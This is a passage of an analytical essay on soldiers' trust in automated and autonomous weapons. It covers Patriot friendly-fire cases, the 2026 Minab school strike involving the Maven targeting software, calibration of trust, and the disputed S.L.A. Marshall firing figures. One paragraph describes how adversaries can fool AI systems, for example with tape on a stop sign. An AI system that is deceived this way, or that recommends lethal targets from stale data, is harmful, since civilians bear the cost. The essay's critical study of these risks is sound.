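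Her argument fits the F/A-18 case better than the Tornado case. In the F/A-18 case, the officer at battalion headquarters had to step into a largely automatic process and apparently lost track of its mode. The crew that shot down the Tornado was attentive, noticing the symbol and querying it within a minute, but lacked the information and practice to doubt what it saw. Experiments on automation bias, such as Horowitz and Kahn's, more closely resemble the Tornado crew's situation, because participants get a machine's answer and a few seconds to respond, with no long watch beforehand.

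### Hawley's remedies

Hawley proposed three changes. The first was that users should accept that the system can be wrong and build trust through experience, learning when to rely on it and when to check it more closely. This is calibration, although he reached the idea by studying an accident rather than by running an experiment.

The second was longer, harder training. Crews would work through difficult cases until they understood how the computer reached its classifications and could tell when to intervene. Frequent simulator sessions alone would not be enough, because the extreme situations in which people most need to intervene are hard to simulate. He also wanted the Army to learn from organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, whose staff stay wary of small errors even when things are going well.

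Third, Hawley wanted engineers and officials to have experienced operators try prototypes early enough for the engineers to act on the results. The Pentagon usually fixes a system's requirements first and leaves most of the testing until the design is nearly finished, when changes are expensive. Hawley's proposal overlaps with the argument of *Machine Failing*.

The Army adopted some of this advice. It accepted that the system is not always right, added more oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But by 2017 it had not lengthened the training much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar mistakes, particularly when events did not follow the script. These results cast doubt on the partial reforms, but the full set of recommended changes has not been tested.

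Hawley did not want crews to mistrust the Patriot in general. If many ballistic missiles arrived at once, operators who checked each one could be overwhelmed, and the automatic mode would be the right choice. Crews therefore have to adjust how much they rely on the computer as the situation changes, which is harder to teach than either trust or suspicion.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, according to KEYT.

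The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, so most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously to the press. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that investigators had submitted the findings to US Central Command in April and that members of Congress demanded their publication in July.

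American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or at least one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked on the targets at once, and planners may have prepared some long before, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking the school.

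The press accounts agree that the intelligence was old. Officials had believed that the site was a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had since changed, but the military had not adequately updated its record. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed that a person had made the final decision to strike, but the inquiry's findings on the role of AI remain unpublished.

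*Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that the unreleased review blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Software that works as designed can still recommend a school as a target if it is given an old record, so Palantir's statement does not rule out that people relied too much on the software.

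Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings from the Pentagon's own target-development software to recheck the old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays their account, says the officials did so for "expediency". If that is right, people acted on one output of their computers and disregarded another that was correct. This complicates the charge of over-reliance, because telling them to trust the machines less would not have helped them notice the alert.

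Officers in a hurry may also have approved the target without trusting the software. The Patriot crew had a minute to decide because they thought a missile was about to hit them, but there was no such deadline for striking a building on an old target list. If commanders set a pace that left no time for checks, the remedy is to slow down or assign more people to check targets, and retraining the officers' attitudes would achieve little.

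Early speculation centred on Claude, an AI model that the company Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon. Lawfare argued that the problem was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it involved AI. Larry Lewis, who had briefed the Defense Science Board's Patriot task force and later advised the government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often result from false assumptions nobody challenges. He said AI that copies existing practice "can speed up that type of error".

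Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. Such a check could well have exposed the error at Minab. But if officials ignored the existing alerts, new ones will help only when someone has the time and authority to stop a strike.

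### Cases that never reach an inquiry

Investigators study accidents, so their reports include few of the cases in which people relied on a machine and were right. Suppose that crews accept a computer's classification in 990 engagements, nine of which end in a friendly-fire accident, and overrule it in ten, one of which does. The accident rate would be 0.9 percent when crews accepted the classification and 10 percent when they overruled it. But nine of the ten accident reports would describe a crew that believed the computer, so overtrust would look like the main danger.

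Nobody has published the figures needed to make this comparison for Maven. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that there is no evidence that Maven's targeting has reduced harm or become more accurate. Changes in the number and kind of strikes could also explain the rise in deaths, so the rise does not by itself show that the software made matters worse. Lewis advised assessing the effects of operations that use AI, since otherwise no one can know whether the tools help.

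Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An alert about the record for Minab is easy to pick out now, but if the software attached the same alert to thousands of records that day, most of them harmless, officials may have learned to disregard it, much as pilots turned off the early ground warning systems. Ignoring the alert would be much harder to excuse if it was rare.

Some people have died because a crew did not believe its equipment. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The display was right, and the crew might have held their fire if they had relied on it more.

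That error left a wreck and a recording, but when people refuse to use a good machine, there is often no such evidence, or the resulting accident seems to have another cause. Before automatic ground collision avoidance began saving pilots, investigators would probably have attributed many crashes to disorientation or a blackout, not to the lack of a machine that could have taken over.

The Patriot nearly provided an example of an accident caused by too little trust. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took the Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before permission can. Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so the restriction caused no deaths and there was no accident to investigate.

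## Whether the reluctance is a fault to be corrected

Writers disagree about what would make soldiers' reluctance to rely on an autonomous system a mistake. Some think this reluctance keeps armed forces from adopting useful machines. Others object only when trust does not match a machine's performance. The military ethicist Jai Galliott, who surveyed the Australian cadets, thinks trust is only part of the problem. The philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks doubt that soldiers can yet trust an autonomous weapon the way they trust one another.

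### Reluctance as a barrier

One argument for removing the reluctance is that machines could keep people out of danger. If a robot can carry ammunition to a trench as well as a soldier can, a commander who sends the soldier risks a life unnecessarily. *Trusted Partners*, a paper for CSET by Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), cites an estimate by researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, that a supply convoy with soldiers in the lead truck and uncrewed trucks behind it would put 37 percent fewer soldiers at risk than current practice.

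Ukraine already uses ground robots to evacuate the wounded, carry supplies and clear mines. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, said these robots were "regularly saving the lives of soldiers". On this view, troops who leave a working robot behind are accepting more casualties, whether or not they realise it. Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) extends the argument to machines that kill enemy soldiers without a human making the decision.

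An enemy may also hesitate less. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults around the world in which 70 percent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 percent of Americans. If Chinese officers share that attitude, their forces might put AI into service faster, though fast adoption helps an enemy only if its machines work. However, the respondents were members of the public, and an earlier study of attitudes to robots found that Americans had the most positive views.

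The number of lives saved also depends on how well the machine works. Suppose uncrewed trucks cut the number of soldiers in a convoy from 100 to 63, but kept getting stuck, so that the convoy spent 60 percent longer in danger. Total exposure would be 63 × 1.6, or about 101 soldiers for the original length of time, so the saving would disappear.

A machine can also require more people near the enemy than its description suggests. In June 2022 the analyst Jack Watling accompanied a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit that was using an autonomous drone. He wrote in War on the Rocks that eight people in a convoy had to enter no-man's land, set up communications equipment and stay for several hours.

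Even supporters of the barrier view tend to qualify it. In *Overcoming the Barriers to Human-Machine Teams*, Hendrickson (2019) wrote that teams have to overcome obstacles to trust "to achieve even a base level of effectiveness", but also that people "must retain a certain level of distrust", because operators who trust a machine too much stop checking it. The barrier argument is convincing for a machine that has proved itself at a particular task, such as the collision avoidance system in the F-16, but it is not a reason to raise soldiers' trust in autonomous machines generally.

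### Matching trust to the machine

Konaev and colleagues treat both too little trust and too much as faults, calling the first a "trust gap" and the second "automation bias". They divide the influences on trust into a person's general disposition, the situation and what the person has learned from experience. Any of these can make trust too low or too high. People under stress or doing several tasks at once tend to accept a machine's advice even when other signs suggest it is wrong. People who see a machine make an early mistake tend to lose more trust than the mistake warrants.

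Experience does not reliably correct the mismatch. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which 25 pilots missed 55 percent of the automation's failures. The more experienced pilots were less likely to notice them. When an automated alert reported an engine fire, every pilot shut the engine down, although the other engine readings were normal.

The missed failures are better evidence of overtrust than the shutdowns, because a pilot can act on a fire alarm while thinking it is probably false. A pilot who ignores a real fire may lose the aircraft, whereas shutting down a healthy engine may be a tolerable mistake if another engine is running.

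Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, argue that people often say they distrust AI and then rely on it too much. They cite road safety research in which drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them, an effect called behavioural adaptation. The test pilot who felt more comfortable flying low because of the collision avoidance system may have been doing the same thing.

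Christianson and colleagues want armed forces to monitor operators as well as machines, much as some carmakers use cameras to check that drivers are watching the road. They would also teach soldiers how people come to trust technology, and introduce AI in stages. The teaching could help soldiers notice when they are growing careless. But Christianson and colleagues also predict that introducing AI early in training will give operators confidence in it, which would be an improvement only if the particular system deserved that confidence.

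A trainer who accepts the calibration view has to be as willing to lower trust as to raise it. The Patriot crews of 2003 needed a course that made them more doubtful of the system. That course would have been a failure under a programme where success meant only increases in trust.

### When nobody knows how reliable the machine is

Soldiers can calibrate their trust in a machine only if someone knows how reliable it is, and finding that out for a new weapon takes a great deal of testing. If a weapon completes *n* independent trials without a mistake, its testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. For the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 such trials, all in conditions like those in which the weapon will be used.

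A war may not resemble the trials. Konaev and colleagues warn that some systems go on learning after they enter service, and that nobody should treat a machine's trustworthiness as permanent. In an Increment interview, *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks says he expects enemies to try very hard to create situations that fool these systems, and he thinks every system has weaknesses they could exploit. He gives the example of putting pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car takes it for a speed limit sign, which doesn't require breaking into the car's software.

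A simple model shows why this is a problem for calibration. Suppose that a machine correctly identifies 95 percent of ordinary targets but only 40 percent of those an enemy has disguised to fool it. Soldiers get 80 percent right in both cases. If the enemy disguises a share *q* of the targets, then:

machine's accuracy = 0.95 − 0.55*q*

The machine becomes worse than the soldiers once the enemy disguises more than about 27 percent of the targets. The enemy chooses this share, *q*, and gains more from raising it when its opponents rely more on the machine. Heavy reliance can therefore lead the enemy to disguise more targets, which lowers the accuracy that justified the reliance.

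The soldiers might also be slow to notice a drop in the machine's accuracy. If it fell from 95 to 80 percent, the machine would still have about a one in five chance of making no more than two errors in its next 20 uses. Two errors would not be alarming, because a machine that was still 95 percent accurate would make at least that many about a quarter of the time. In combat, nobody may find out which identifications were wrong.

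*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics who call autonomous weapons too unreliable to use treat reliability as a simple measure. The same objection applies to people who consider the weapons reliable enough. A single percentage from a test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in a different place, against a different enemy and with a different crew.

Uncertainty about a machine is not always a reason to leave it behind. Human soldiers also face enemies who adapt, and commanders send them into battle without knowing how often they make mistakes. Refusing to use a machine also carries a risk, since the machine might have saved lives. The reasonable response depends on how much harm a mistake would do, which is little for a cheap guided drone and a great deal for a robot that fires near civilians.

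Calibrating soldiers' trust is still a sensible aim in these conditions, but instructors often have no correct level of trust to teach. Soldiers can learn what the tests covered, how an enemy might fool the machine, and which signs suggest that conditions have changed. If nobody has that information, a soldier's caution is a fair response to ignorance, and more testing would reduce that ignorance more than training would.

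### What soldiers will tolerate

Galliott (2018) writes in *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems* that military leaders have typically treated the relationship between soldiers and machines as a matter of trust, and trust as an engineering problem with a largely technical solution, but argues that engineering is only one part of the challenge.

A later paper, *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance*, develops the idea of tolerance and distinguishes it from acceptance and trust. It defines tolerance as resilience to "autonomy estrangement", an uncanny sense of isolation and displacement that some people feel because of their beliefs about robots, correct or not. A sergeant might trust three robots completely and still resent that they have replaced three members of her squad. Evidence that the robots are reliable would not reduce her resentment, because she already believes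 they are.

Professional identity is one reason for such resentment, as it was for the naval aviators who rejected an uncrewed helicopter in the 1960s. Organisations can ease or worsen the resentment. Roff told the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that armed forces might have "the best robotic autonomous widget in the world" and still not use it as its designers intended if they had not prepared their culture, incentives and training for it.

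Soldiers may also worry about their own skills. Some military ethicists argue that people learn to make moral decisions in war partly by being present and making them. If machines made most of those decisions, soldiers might get too little practice for the difficult work among civilians that an army would still need them to do.

Responsibility for killing raises a harder moral problem. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible if an autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. He considered its designers, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself, and found none of these answers satisfactory. Danks says that in practice, Western armed forces would hold the person who deployed the weapon responsible. A soldier who expects to be blamed for a machine's decision has a good reason to hesitate, even if the machine is usually right.

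A soldier may feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does even if no court would hold them responsible. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, compares the weapon's user with the commander of a Marine company, who cannot control every Marine in the field but still feels morally responsible for what they do. Alexander thinks the user could feel the same and suffer moral injury, which is damage to a person's conscience from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts they believe are wrong.

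Alexander contrasts his view with that of Massimiliano Cappuccio, Galliott and Fady Alnajjar, who argue that sending autonomous weapons in place of people is ethically imperative because it would reduce moral injury and other psychological harm. Alexander describes his argument as a theoretical exploration, so it cannot establish how often such injuries would occur. Galliott's position also shows that someone can take soldiers' tolerance seriously and still want the weapons.

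Tolerance has two weaknesses as a guide to whether reluctance is justified. First, social discomfort can protect a group's status in ways that harm other people. Pilots who resist a good drone because it threatens their careers may leave troops on the ground with less support. Second, armed forces could try to manage tolerance as they have tried to manage trust. The subtitle of *Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* includes the phrase "new tools for monitoring acceptance, trust, and tolerance". An army could use such tools to find out which jobs its soldiers think a machine should not do, or to identify the soldiers who object and try to change their minds.

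### Whether trust is the right attitude

Roff and Danks (2018), in *"Trust but Verify"*, distinguish two kinds of trust. One depends only on judging how predictable or reliable something is, and people can have it in any tool. The other depends on understanding someone's values, beliefs and dispositions. In a set of slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call the two "thin" and "thick" trust and use them to build an argument:

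- Soldiers need only thin trust in equipment. They have to know what a rifle will do, and any explanation of why it does so is purely mechanical.
- Soldiers need thick trust in one another. Battles change quickly and training cannot cover every situation, so they have to understand why a comrade acts in order to judge what that comrade will do in a new situation.
- An autonomous weapon can adapt to new situations and behave in new ways in familiar ones, so soldiers cannot predict it as they would a rifle.
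- It does not have human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are unlikely to understand it as they would a comrade.

They conclude that greater autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future. If they are right, a soldier who refuses to treat such a weapon as a teammate has understood it correctly. The soldiers in the Armaments Center survey who rejected the idea of a robot "battle buddy" would be examples.

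The argument depends on how much a soldier needs to predict. Nobody can foresee each move of a good chess program, but anyone can predict that it will beat a beginner. Likewise, a soldier might not know which route a robot will take through a building but still have good evidence that it will stay inside. This reply fails in Danks's own example, because a soldier who tells a robot to clear a room of hostile forces may not know whom it will classify as hostile, and so cannot predict the outcome that matters most.

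Roff and Danks were also writing about weapons that select targets, respond to changes around them and make their own plans. Many military systems are much narrower. For example, a pilot doesn't need to understand the values of a collision avoidance system that always levels the wings and pulls up.

Roff and Danks do not think thick trust is impossible in principle. Their slides suggest three changes that might produce it, and they think all three may be necessary. A specialist soldier could act as the weapon's handler, like the handler of a military dog. The whole unit could train with the weapon from basic training or on low-stakes missions. The military could also change how it develops and buys such weapons, so that everyone involved understands them and their uses.

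A handler would probably help, since people who trusted the operator of the robot dog Spot also tended to trust the robot. But most of the unit would then have thick trust in the handler, who understood the machine, and through the handler something closer to thin trust in the weapon.

British defence researchers have taken up the argument in a milder form. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a training card that the King's Centre for Military Ethics produced with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, lists the changes Roff and Danks want as better training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It connects these with the ministry's November 2024 rules on AI, which require qualified staff, explainable systems and assessment throughout a system's life. These measures should help soldiers predict what a machine will do, but it is less clear that they would give soldiers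 the understanding of values that Roff and Danks consider necessary.

In 2011 the philosopher Thomas Simpson made a related argument about civilians in wars against insurgents, which he thought an army could win only with the local population's trust. He argued that relying on someone because you can predict them is weaker than trusting them to take your interests into account, and that the most important kind of trust usually rests on the other person's good character. Robots do not have good character and would sometimes follow their rules even when the results were perverse, so he concluded that civilians could not rationally trust them in this way.

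Simpson then considered robots that could act from good motives. People would begin to care about such robots and regard them as morally responsible. Sending them to die would be little better than sending soldiers, and the main moral reason for using robots would disappear. He also thought a government that risked only machines would look uncommitted, because it could leave at any time without having lost anyone.

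A later critic replied that civilians rarely know a foreign soldier's character well enough to rely on it. They may instead trust soldiers to do their job because the army has rules and punishes those who break them. People trust their regular car mechanic in a similar way, without knowing whether the mechanic is a good person. The critic added that civilians might take the use of robots as a sign that a foreign government meant to stay, because a government with no casualties would face less pressure at home to withdraw.

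The reply is persuasive about soldiers among strangers, but less so about soldiers in the same squad, who live together for months and learn about one another's character. Still, they may not need that kind of trust in everything that fights beside them. A soldier can depend on a bridge without trusting it as a person, and can depend on a robot with a known record for a limited job. If that is enough, soldiers can use a machine while remaining reluctant to trust it as a comrade, and armed forces that want their machines used do not need to remove that reluctance.

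### Doubts as a check on commanders and suppliers

The people who choose an autonomous system usually bear less of the risk than the people who use it. If it fails in combat, the soldiers beside it may die. A supplier wants to sell it, and an official may have promised to deliver it. Soldiers' doubts can therefore reveal problems that others have reason to ignore, as happened when Apache crews left behind a drone that the Army was still praising in print.

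Christianson and colleagues describe a civilian case in which this kind of check was missing. Boeing moved the engines on its 737 Max, which changed how the aircraft flew. It then added software to make the aircraft handle like the older 737, to avoid the cost of certifying a new aircraft and retraining pilots. When a sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two aircraft crashed while their pilots were fighting the software, and the first crash killed 189 people. Christianson and colleagues blame misplaced trust "at multiple levels", including Boeing's trust in the software and the regulator's trust in Boeing.

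*Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) argues that talk of trust can keep such questions from arising. It analyses British, American and Australian military documents and finds that they present trust as something armed forces must build so that personnel, the public and allies will accept robots and AI. This focus leaves out political questions, such as whom the armed forces will use the machines against and why. An analysis of documents cannot show what officials privately think, but this one supports González's objection that they take the arrival of such machines for granted.

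Promises of human control can serve the same purpose. Balis and O'Neill (2022) write in *Trust in AI* that the traditional response to doubts about military AI has been to insist on "meaningful human control" to create confidence and trust. Control is valuable because it lets someone stop a mistake. If officials value it mainly because it reassures people, they may be tempted to give it up once people feel reassured.

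Danks expects responsibility to restrain commanders too. Armed forces blame the person who deployed a weapon, which he thinks gives commanders a strong reason not to use one they don't trust. He also wants a person to make a deliberate decision before each mission, since it may be impossible to recall the weapon afterwards. Both safeguards work best when the person deciding is free to say no. A junior soldier under orders may doubt the weapon and take the risk of using it without having that freedom.

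Soldiers' doubts are a poor safeguard when other people bear the risk. A crew might like a weapon that fires early because it protects them, even if it endangers civilians or, as the Patriot did, friendly pilots. Some philosophers argue that the central moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. Soldiers can say a great deal about the risks they would take on themselves, but someone else has to represent the interests of civilians.

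Soldiers' doubts can also be wrong, and the soldiers themselves may lose more than anyone else if a good machine goes unused. This is a reason to investigate their complaints. An army that records why a unit left a machine behind can find out whether the machine, the training or the unit was at fault, but it loses that information if it first persuades the unit to stop complaining.

### Three kinds of reluctance

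Each of the four positions is right about some soldiers, because soldiers are reluctant for different reasons. A soldier may have a false belief about a machine, may have correctly judged it unreliable, or may have a moral objection that better performance would not remove.

| Reason for reluctance | Example | What could properly change it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Some pilots heard that the collision avoidance system had failed, although none of the crashed aircraft carried it | Accurate records, demonstrations and experience |
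| Sound judgement | Cadets on a long march left behind a robot dog that was slow and loud | A better machine, or a task that suits it |
| Moral objection | Some people believe that only a human should decide to kill | Moral argument, or a change in the machine's role |

Evidence and training are most useful for correcting false beliefs. A briefing that tells pilots which aircraft carried the system makes their beliefs more accurate, and any increase in trust results from that accuracy. False beliefs in a machine's favour should be corrected too, such as the belief that a weapon with a good record on the test range will do as well against an enemy who uses decoys.

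Soldiers who mistrust a machine because it has given them poor results are making a sound judgement, and training can rightly change it only if their inexperience caused those results. Practice with a drone that cannot fly in rain will only teach soldiers to leave it behind on wet days. Caution about a machine that nobody has tested properly is also sound, because the soldiers are right that little is known about it.

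Moral objections, by contrast, need not involve any mistake about the machine. Galliott and Wyatt cite an earlier survey in which the most common reason for opposing lethal autonomous weapons was that only humans should decide to end a life. Philosophers have defended such objections. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might tell soldiers from civilians well enough for some limited uses, but he argues, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that the duty to distinguish between them does not rest only on the consequences of an attack. On such a view, a weapon could make fewer errors than a person and still be wrong to use.

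Others would reply that the people the more accurate weapon would have spared matter more than the soldier's principle. This is a serious argument and might change a soldier's mind, but test results can't settle it because it is about what is right.

Some moral objections depend on facts. A soldier who objects because nobody would be responsible for a wrongful killing might accept the weapon if the law clearly made someone responsible. One who objects because the machine cannot recognise a surrender might accept it if tests convincingly showed that it could.

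Researchers could separate the three kinds of reluctance by asking what would change a soldier's mind. They could first ask what the soldier believes about the machine and check the answer against the machine's record. They could then ask whether the soldier would use it if independent tests showed that it made half as many errors as a person. A soldier who says yes is worried about performance, while one who says no probably has a moral or social objection.

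In Horowitz's survey of American civilians, many opponents of autonomous weapons dropped their opposition when the question described the weapons as protective and effective. Those who remained opposed may have had moral objections or may not have believed the description.

The questionnaires researchers commonly use do not distinguish between reasons for mistrust. A pilot who believes a rumour, a cadet who has watched a robot stumble through the woods and an officer who thinks machines should not kill could all give an autonomous weapon the same low score. A course that raised all three scores equally would have corrected at most one mistake, the pilot's belief in the rumour.

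## Whether soldiers may be persuaded to trust, and the comparison with training them to kill

González suggests that trainers might one day persuade soldiers to trust robots without question, since they appear to have overcome soldiers' "deeply ingrained aversion to destroying human life". This assumes that soldiers had a strong aversion to killing and that training removed it. The best-known evidence for both assumptions comes from one writer, and historians who looked for his data could not find it.

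### How many infantrymen fired

S. L. A. Marshall, a journalist who served as a US Army historian in the Second World War, published *Men Against Fire* in 1947. He wrote that on average no more than 15 percent of the men in an infantry company fired at the enemy during an engagement, and that even in the most aggressive companies only one in four did. He said he had learned this by questioning companies as a group after a fight. He explained it partly by a fear of aggression that Americans absorb in childhood, which holds them back in battle without their realising it. He later reported that 55 percent fired in Korea and that close to 100 percent often did in Vietnam.

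Dave Grossman, a retired US Army officer and psychologist, based a theory of training on these figures. In his encyclopedia entry *Aggression and Violence* (1999), he argues that terrified people stop reasoning and fall back on a primitive part of the brain that resists killing other humans. After the war, the Army began replacing ordinary target practice with man-shaped targets that pop up and fall when hit. This is operant conditioning, in which a learner responds to a cue and is rewarded by the result. Grossman credits such methods with raising the firing rate to about 55 percent in Korea and 95 percent in Vietnam. He compares them to fire drills and flight simulators, which prepare people to act correctly when they are too frightened to think.

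### The missing data

In the 1980s the military historian Roger Spiller and Harold Leinbaugh, who had commanded a rifle company in Europe, separately tried to trace Marshall's numbers. Fredric Smoler described their findings in *The Secret of the Soldiers Who Didn't Shoot* (American Heritage, 1989). In his book, Marshall said he had interviewed about 400 companies, but he said 603 in lectures and "something over 500" in 1957. He also said each company took two to four days. By Spiller's most generous calculation, interviewing 400 companies would have taken him until October or November 1946, more than a year after the war ended.

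Marshall's assistant, who usually attended the interviews in Europe, could not remember him ever asking who had fired. Spiller found no sign of the necessary statistics in Marshall's letters or surviving notebooks. Leinbaugh found one set of interview notes, in which soldiers repeatedly mentioned firing their weapons.

Marshall did conduct thorough interviews on Makin Island in the Pacific in 1943, but the problem described in the Army's history of that battle was too much shooting. Two colleagues had edited and partly rewritten the history from his manuscript. An engineer who had not seen any enemy shouted that there were 150 Japanese soldiers in the trees, and men fired at bushes and kept firing when officers ordered them to stop. According to *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Engen, 2011), Marshall wrote in his memoirs that he chose not to report the excessive firing at the time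 because he thought too little firing was the more serious problem.

For *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, Chambers (2003) interviewed Frank Brennan, an officer who had escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea in 1953. Brennan remembered about half a dozen tired men in a bunker and a general with a steno pad who asked what they had seen and done. Marshall took few notes, and who had fired came up only incidentally. Unlike the assistant, Brennan remembered Marshall occasionally asking directly who had fired, but neither man remembered a systematic count. Chambers concludes that the famous figure for the Second World War was probably a guess. However, Brennan was recalling events from almost fifty years earlier and had not seen Marshall at work in that war.

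One of Marshall's defenders, in a letter to American Heritage (1989), listed other unpopular claims he had made, such as that soldiers carried too much into combat, and asked whether he had invented all of those too. Even if those claims were right, he could still have made up a percentage.

Grossman responds that other research supports the same conclusion: surveys of French officers in the 1860s, data on firing in the American Civil War, the British army's laser re-enactments of old battles, and FBI studies of police officers. These might show that people in many conflicts fired rarely or badly, but they would not by themselves show that the reason was a reluctance to kill. They also cannot replace the wartime data that Marshall claimed to have.

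Other studies do not support Marshall. British and Canadian weapons specialists studied more than 100 rifle companies in north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945, and questioned private soldiers as well as officers. Engen found no indication that the specialists had noticed widespread failure to fire. Canadian infantry officers who filled in questionnaires about their battles complained of too much undisciplined firing and never of too little. The absence of such reports is weaker evidence than a count, as Engen acknowledges, but people whose job was to study how infantrymen used their weapons would probably have noticed if four in five were not using them.

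### What survives of the claim

Some soldiers in each battle surely did not fire, and a few American wartime reports treated this as a problem. Resistance to killing is one possible reason, but Engen lists others, including fear, exhaustion, having no visible target, and informal truces on quiet parts of the front. Some soldiers were following orders. Canadian instructors taught troops to hold their fire until the enemy was close, because shooting early wasted ammunition and revealed their position.

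Even if the 15 percent figure were right, it would not show that most men were unable to kill. Engen points out that Marshall could not have interviewed many companies more than once, so he could not have known whether the same men held back each time. If every man had an independent 15 percent chance of firing in each action, about 80 percent of the men (1 − 0.85¹⁰) would have fired at least once after ten actions.

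The high rate for Vietnam has better support. Russell Glenn surveyed 258 veterans of the US Army's 1st Cavalry Division in 1987 and summarised the results in a 2002 article on HistoryNet. Only nine said they had never fired at the enemy. Because men might hide their own failures, Glenn also asked about their comrades. The veterans estimated that about 84 percent of comrades with individual weapons fired in a typical engagement. Many of the others had good reasons not to fire. Medics were treating the wounded, commanders were directing the fight, and men at the back of a column risked hitting those in front. Fear also kept some men from firing, but usually only briefly.

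These were estimates from memory, made about two decades after much of the fighting. Glenn also warned that results from Vietnam could not be applied to the Second World War. Without a sound figure for the earlier war, nobody can say whether, or by how much, the firing rate rose. Chambers notes that another historian, Kelly Jordan, accepts Marshall's figures for Korea but attributes them to smaller squads and more automatic weapons. Training with realistic targets may well help soldiers to shoot quickly and accurately, but Marshall's figures are not evidence that it overcame an aversion to killing.

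Believing the numbers could be dangerous. Spiller told Smoler about an inexperienced American lieutenant who walked into an ambush with a South Vietnamese patrol in 1971. The Vietnamese soldiers took cover to get their bearings, while the lieutenant jumped up and fired his rifle until an American captain tackled him. The lieutenant explained that he had been taught that only a quarter of troops fire and that he had to set an example. His instructors had prepared him to correct a reluctance to fire that the men beside him did not have. An army that assumes, without checking, that its soldiers undertrust machines could make a similar mistake.

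### Pulling a trigger and judging a machine

Deciding how far to trust a machine differs from shooting at pop-up targets. A shooting drill has a clear cue, a movement that takes a second or two, and an immediate result. A soldier judging a robot has to weigh how it performed last week, the current weather and what will happen if it is wrong. The right level of trust also changes with the conditions, so an automatic response will sometimes be wrong.

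Soldiers also keep learning after a course ends. Those who have learned to rely on a robot will see it fail, and in several of the experiments described earlier, people who saw a machine make mistakes trusted it less. Unquestioning trust is therefore hard to maintain unless the machine rarely fails or its mistakes stay hidden.

The comparison with training soldiers to kill fits reliance better than trust. Accepting a computer's recommendation can be as quick as pulling a trigger, and trainers can drill it in the same way. The US Army's rote drills for Patriot crews before 2003 came close to this, regardless of what the crews privately thought of the computer. González's fear is realistic in one respect, because an army can teach soldiers to obey a machine quickly without first convincing them that they should.

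Drills can also teach people when to refuse. Police and soldiers practise with targets they must not shoot, such as unarmed bystanders, and a drill with a machine could also include wrong answers, to reward soldiers for paying attention. Suppose soldiers must accept or reject a computer's answers in 100 practice cases. If the computer is always right, a soldier who accepts everything without looking scores 100, the same as a careful one. If it is wrong in 20 cases, one who accepts everything scores 80, while one who catches 15 of the errors and rejects no correct answers scores 95.

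*Military Leaders' Obligation to Justify Killing in War to their Soldiers* (2005) accepts that armies may train soldiers to kill by reflex, but argues that these soldiers will probably reconsider what they did, and may suffer great guilt if they cannot justify it. Leaders who give such training therefore owe them help with the moral question. The same reasoning applies to a soldier who approves a machine's target by reflex and afterwards learns that it was a school. A soldier who had known that the computer was usually right would have some justification, which one who had merely learned to press the button would lack.

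### Error rates, manners and faces

One way to judge a method of persuasion is to ask whether it would raise soldiers' trust even in a bad machine. A method that would do so is manipulating soldiers, because informing them should lower their trust in such a machine.

| Method | Likely effect if the machine is reliable | Likely effect if it is unreliable |
|---|---|---|
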